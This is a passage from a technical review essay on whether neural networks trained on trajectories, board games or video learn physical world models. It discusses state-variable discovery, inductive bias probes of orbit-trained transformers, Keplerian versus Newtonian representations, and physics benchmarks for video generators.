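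The missing constant could affect the test of the "do nothing" command. In training, a forward movement of x, measured in units of the usual spacing between recorded positions, becomes 0.267x − 1/3. Standing still is therefore −1/3, while an input of 0 means driving forward by 1.25 units. If the tests by Wang and colleagues passed "do nothing" to NWM as 0, a faithful model should have shown forward movement. The audit doesn't cover their experiments, so it is unclear whether this happened. Apon and colleagues also found that leaving out only the constant barely increased the visual error, so the omission may explain little of the drift.

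## Whether networks trained on motion find physical laws

All of these tests need a system whose state variables the experimenters already know. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead asked whether a program could work out from video alone how many state variables a system has and what they might be.

### Counting the variables in a video

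One of the nine systems Chen and colleagues studied was a double pendulum, in which a second rod hangs from the end of the first. Four numbers describe its state, an angle and an angular velocity for each rod, while a single video image of it contains 49,152 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained a network to compress the last two images into a much shorter code and predict the next two from that code. They then estimated the number of independent ways the code varied.

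The estimate comes from counting neighbours. Doubling the radius around a code takes in about 4 times as many neighbours if the codes lie on a surface, and about 16 times as many if they fill a four-dimensional space. For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.71 dimensions, which corresponds to a factor of 26.

Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because each position comes with a velocity. This gave the right answer for the double pendulum, for a device with two swinging sticks (4.89, rounded to 4) and for a double pendulum with a spring as its first arm (5.34, rounded to 6). Ordinary rounding would have given 5 in all three cases, so the method relied on a little knowledge of physics. The estimates can be close to the true count because that count doesn't depend on the choice of variables. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change the distances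 between codes but not the number of independent directions.

To find the variables, a second network compressed the code into exactly four numbers and then rebuilt the code from them. Any invertible transformation of those numbers would have worked equally well, so the training did not favour angles and angular velocities. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that two of the variables loosely matched the angles of the arms, while the other two matched nothing the team tried, including velocities and energies. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

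A small network trained on labelled examples could still partly recover the textbook quantities from the four variables, with errors of about 10 degrees for the two angles and of 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. The four variables also made long rollouts more stable, because they left no spare dimensions for errors to grow in. Predictions that passed through a longer code soon turned into blurred images or plain background, because errors could push the code to values that match no possible state of the pendulum.

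Some pairs of familiar quantities do not fully specify a system's state. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single pendulum's kinetic and potential energy could replace its angle and angular velocity. But a pendulum has the same two energies when it rises past 30 degrees as when it falls back past it, and a moment later the energies in the two cases differ. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), required the variables to change smoothly over time and found that the state space was highly disorganized without this constraint. Smoothness makes the variables easier to work with, but many different sets of variables are smooth.

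### A transformer trained on orbits

A network might predict motion well without finding the law behind it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The same law applies to many things besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits also finds Newton's law.

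The network was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted a planet's next bin the way a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned besides the orbits by giving it small amounts of data about something new. Many rules fit a small dataset, so a network that extends it to new cases has to favour some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the planet's Newtonian state.

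The probe is easiest to follow for a system with finitely many states. One of their examples is a token on a line of five positions, which starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2. The procedure is as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every history of moves.
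2. The experimenter gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and labels 100 histories accordingly. If position 2 gets a 1, so do both of the histories above.
3. A copy of the trained network learns from these 100 examples and then labels other histories.
4. The experimenter repeats this with new random labels until there are 100 such copies, each made from the original network.
5. The experimenter compares the labels that the copies give to pairs of histories.

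Two measures summarise the comparison. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if the copies give the same label to histories that lead to the same state. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if they often give different labels to histories that lead to different states. With a perfect network, the labels would always match for the first kind of pair and match half the time for the second, since two random labels coincide half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that labelled every history 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and get 0 on D-IB.

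These measures depend only on which histories share a state, so relabelling the discs on an Othello board from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" would not change them. That relabelling did determine whether linear probes of Othello-GPT succeeded.

### The line and the Othello board

The networks did moderately well on the line and less well on Othello. The table gives the scores for three of the five designs that Vafa and colleagues tested. "Trained" networks had first learned to predict moves, while "untrained" ones started the probe with random weights.

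| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time. The LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a memory from one move to the next, did better on the line than the transformer, which does not. Scores on the line were high with two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions.

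The trained networks seem to have kept mainly the information useful for predicting moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, and two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer trained on Othello confused boards more often when they had the same legal moves, with a D-IB of 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A network fine-tuned to output the board often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one.

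The Othello scores are harder to interpret than they look, because the untrained transformer scored at least as well as the trained one but was far worse at learning real tasks about the board. When Vafa and colleagues had networks learn to identify which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

They report that networks with better probe scores learned such tasks better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the signs. When recalculated from their tables, the correlations between their summary score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and accuracy are almost exactly the reported size but negative, at about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so higher scores went with worse learning. One untrained network accounts for much of this, since its score of 23 is five times the next highest. The probe may still measure something useful,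 but these figures don't show that it predicts success on new tasks.

### Forces that follow no law

Random labels don't work for an orbit, which has infinitely many possible states, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the orbit network to predict weighted sums of the planet's state variables, such as 0.3 times one coordinate plus 0.8 times one component of velocity. They compared the copies with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

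They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then had it predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. Across five random samples, the search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from an oracle that averaged the two most similar labelled examples, the search found Newton's law every time.

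The five samples came from the same kind of simulated system, and if the network's predictions follow no simple law, a search for one will fit their errors and find a different formula each time. The different formulas therefore don't show that the network had a separate law for each galaxy. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which was never more than 0.001 in the simulation, the first formula is practically a constant.

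The oracle also had an unfair advantage in this test, because it received the planet's mass as part of the true state. The network had to infer the mass from two labelled forces per orbit in its fine-tuning data, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A planet twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard and moves in the same way. But this can't explain the whole failure, because the network still did badly on our solar system, where Vafa and colleagues removed the planet's mass by scaling the forces in each sequence so that the largest was 1. In another experiment, two bodies of similar mass circled each other, so both masses could be inferred from their motion, but the search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

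### Bins, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in the network's design. The first was the 7,000 bins, each of which is given a random code when training begins. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which ones are close together.

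In the network that Vafa's team released, a linear probe could read a bin's coordinate from its code with an R² of about 0.86. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 times the Earth's distance from the sun, which is more than Saturn's distance. The network predicted the orbits so well that it must have had more exact information in some other form. But a force that depends on distance is hard to compute without a good map. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

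The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa's team had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors accumulate when the network runs on its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this problem by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue an orbit from a slightly wrong history. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data.

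Good predictions still didn't produce a good code for the force. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues probed every layer for the force's strength and its two components. They also probed for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and for a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. These are the best R² values:

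| Positions in context | Force variables | Ellipse variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the network with a short context is Newtonian, because it computes forces, and the one with a long context is Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to past positions and continues the curve. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, since a curve fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a velocity calculated from two.

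The near-perfect force code is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration,

and the acceleration is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only the current and previous positions therefore has little to compute except the force. Conversely, one can recover the force from a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output. With Liu's time step, this is accurate to 0.3% for a circular orbit of radius 1, though much less accurate for a planet passing close to the sun. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude variables that are as easy to read from a network's input or output as from its interior. This case comes close to that, although here the reading takes both.

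The evidence also comes only from linear probes. An R² of 0.9 is too high to conclude that the long-context network has no force variables. Showing which variables each network uses would require intervening on the representation of the force or the ellipse.

### Two descriptions of one orbit

Variables other than position and velocity can also describe a planet's state. Suppose the strength of the sun's pull is known, and the planet moves in a plane, in a known direction (say anticlockwise), on a closed but not circular orbit. Its position and velocity are then four numbers, and so are the ellipse's size, shape and orientation plus the planet's place on it. Each set determines the other, so switching between them is another change of coordinates.

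For example, suppose a planet's closest point to the sun is at distance r = 1, where its speed is v = 1.2, in units that make the sun's pull at distance 1 equal to 1. Two standard formulas give the ellipse. Half its long axis is a, where 1/a = 2/r − v² = 0.56, so a is 1.79. The eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long ellipse, is rv² − 1 = 0.44 at the closest point. The farthest point is at distance a(1 + e) = 2.57, and one orbit takes 15 units of time.

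An emulator can predict the undisturbed orbit exactly with either description. With position and velocity, it computes the force at each moment and updates the velocity. With the ellipse, three of the four variables never change, so the emulator only has to move the planet along the curve at the right speed.

Now suppose that something slows the planet from 1.2 to 1.1 at its closest point:

| | Before the push | After the push |
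|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | 1 and 1.2 | 1 and 1.1 |
| Half the long axis (a) | 1.79 | 1.27 |
| Eccentricity (e) | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Farthest distance | 2.57 | 1.53 |
| Time for one orbit | 15.0 | 8.9 |

The emulator that uses position and velocity needs only to subtract 0.1 from the speed. An emulator that treats the ellipse as fixed predicts that the planet will still travel out to 2.57, but the planet will turn back at 1.53. This error comes from the rule that the ellipse never changes, not from the choice of variables. An emulator could recalculate a and e after each push and be right every time, but its rule would be more complicated because the same push has different effects at different places on the orbit.

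We can't tell from undisturbed orbits which rule an emulator follows. This is a more extreme form of the braked cart problem, because the training data contain no pushes at all. A network with a long context would also be slow to recover from a push, because most of the positions it sees would still lie on the old ellipse. A network with a context of two would have all the information it needs after seeing two positions on the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the mechanism can handle situations far from its training data, but their experiments don't include pushes.

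### A missing world model or a different one?

The orbit comparison suggests that a network could fail the first study's test even if it had a good Keplerian state, meaning an ellipse and a place on it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could quickly learn weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities. These sums are complicated functions of the Keplerian variables, and the 100 examples in each dataset may be too few to learn them. The orbit version of the probe has to specify which functions count as simple, and that depends on the variables the experimenter starts with. The version for finite systems avoids this problem because it uses random labels and depends only on which histories share a state.

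The training data didn't favor Newton's description either. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a fixed ellipse at any time. For a single planet, this agrees exactly with Newton's law, but the simulation never had to calculate a force. A network that also used ellipses without calculating forces would therefore have emulated the simulation faithfully.

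Still, nobody has shown that Vafa's network had a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues found ellipse variables in networks they trained themselves, on simpler data with continuous coordinates. They report only one probe of Vafa's network, which tested its map of the bins, and a poor map makes both an ellipse and a force harder to compute. Repeating the inductive bias probe with weighted sums of the ellipse's size, shape and orientation as the targets could settle the matter. If the network learned these quickly, it would have a different world model from the one Vafa and colleagues looked for. If it failed again, it would look more like a network that had learned to continue orbits without any compact state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only a world model that someone has specified in advance.

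The first study shows that the network had no Newtonian state it could easily reuse for new tasks, which matters to anyone hoping that such networks will discover physical laws. The network may still have had a different world model, and the second study makes a Keplerian one plausible. But a network that keeps its ellipse fixed would emulate only an undisturbed planet.

### Physics tests of video generators

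Video generators have to find regularities in pixels instead of coordinates. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each generator received either the last image before the main event or up to three seconds of video, and had to produce the next five seconds. The score combined four comparisons with the real video: where things moved, where and when they moved, how much they moved in each place, and how far the pixels differed. Motamed and colleagues filmed every event twice and set 100% at the agreement between the two recordings. The best generator scored 29.5%, and realistic-looking videos were no more accurate than the others.

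Those generators are now old, and the test itself had faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) refined 57.6% of the test's samples and improved more than a third of its text prompts. The rankings of six generators on the old and new versions had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.46, so about four of the 15 pairs of generators changed order.

A score based on where things move also can't show whether a generator has the wrong law or only the wrong starting state. Suppose a ball's path covers a strip 10 pixels wide, and a generator shows the ball rolling correctly but 5 pixels to one side. The two strips share 5 pixels of their combined 15-pixel width, so the overlap score is 0.33 even though the ball obeys the right law. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) instead checks measurements from the video against specific laws, such as constant acceleration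 in free fall or the height to which a liquid rises in a thin tube. It tested eight generators on 40 tasks and separated failures from videos that didn't show enough to measure. Videos could be consistent from frame to frame and still fail the physical tests.

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the law, the starting state and the rollout separately. They fine-tuned six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators were trained only to reproduce the videos, with no physical law in the training target. The inputs were the first image, the ceiling's movement and two lengths that determine how fast the lamp swings. When the lengths were wrong, the generators relied on the image instead.

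This set-up allows a test that the orbit studies lacked, because the experimenter can change the force partway through. Six seconds into a video, Li and colleagues halved the shaking, stopped it or switched it to something else. Wan, the most accurate generator, followed the change correctly in 60 of 63 cases, while SANA, the least accurate, did so in 27. A generator that had only memorised how lamps swing in earthquakes would have continued the old motion.

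They then tested three parts of the pendulum's behaviour, each a finer correction than the one before. With all six generators, the lamp swung most strongly when the shaking matched its natural rhythm. Five also kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod allows and reproduced the way a pendulum's swings take longer as they get larger. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees, so a model of a one-metre pendulum without this effect would be more than a third of a swing ahead after five swings. The effect accounted for only 0.74% of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared displacement, yet five generators learned it. Vakalis's networks, by contrast, left out a constant that would have reduced their total loss by 0.3%. However, the test was lenient, because a generator passed if its behaviour was closer to a real pendulum's than to that of one without the effect.

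Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the lamp obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the generator, so their tests don't show whether any generator has a variable for the lamp's angle. Each generator produces two seconds of video at a time and passes only the images to the next stretch. Those images have to carry the whole state, because the lamp's swing takes about a minute to die away and the latest two seconds of shaking reveal little about how the lamp is swinging.

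The generators were weakest at inferring the lamp's state. When Li and colleagues gave them a single image of the lamp at 60 degrees, with no shaking, only Wan made it swing, and only in three of four attempts. In videos from Hunyuan, the second most accurate generator overall, the lamp hung motionless at an angle. But after two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, Hunyuan continued the swing correctly, including the slower rhythm of large swings. It had apparently learned the law but failed to apply it when given only one image. The training videos may explain this. Each began with the lamp at rest, presumably hanging straight down, so a generator could learn that a lamp in a single first image stays still until the ceiling moves.
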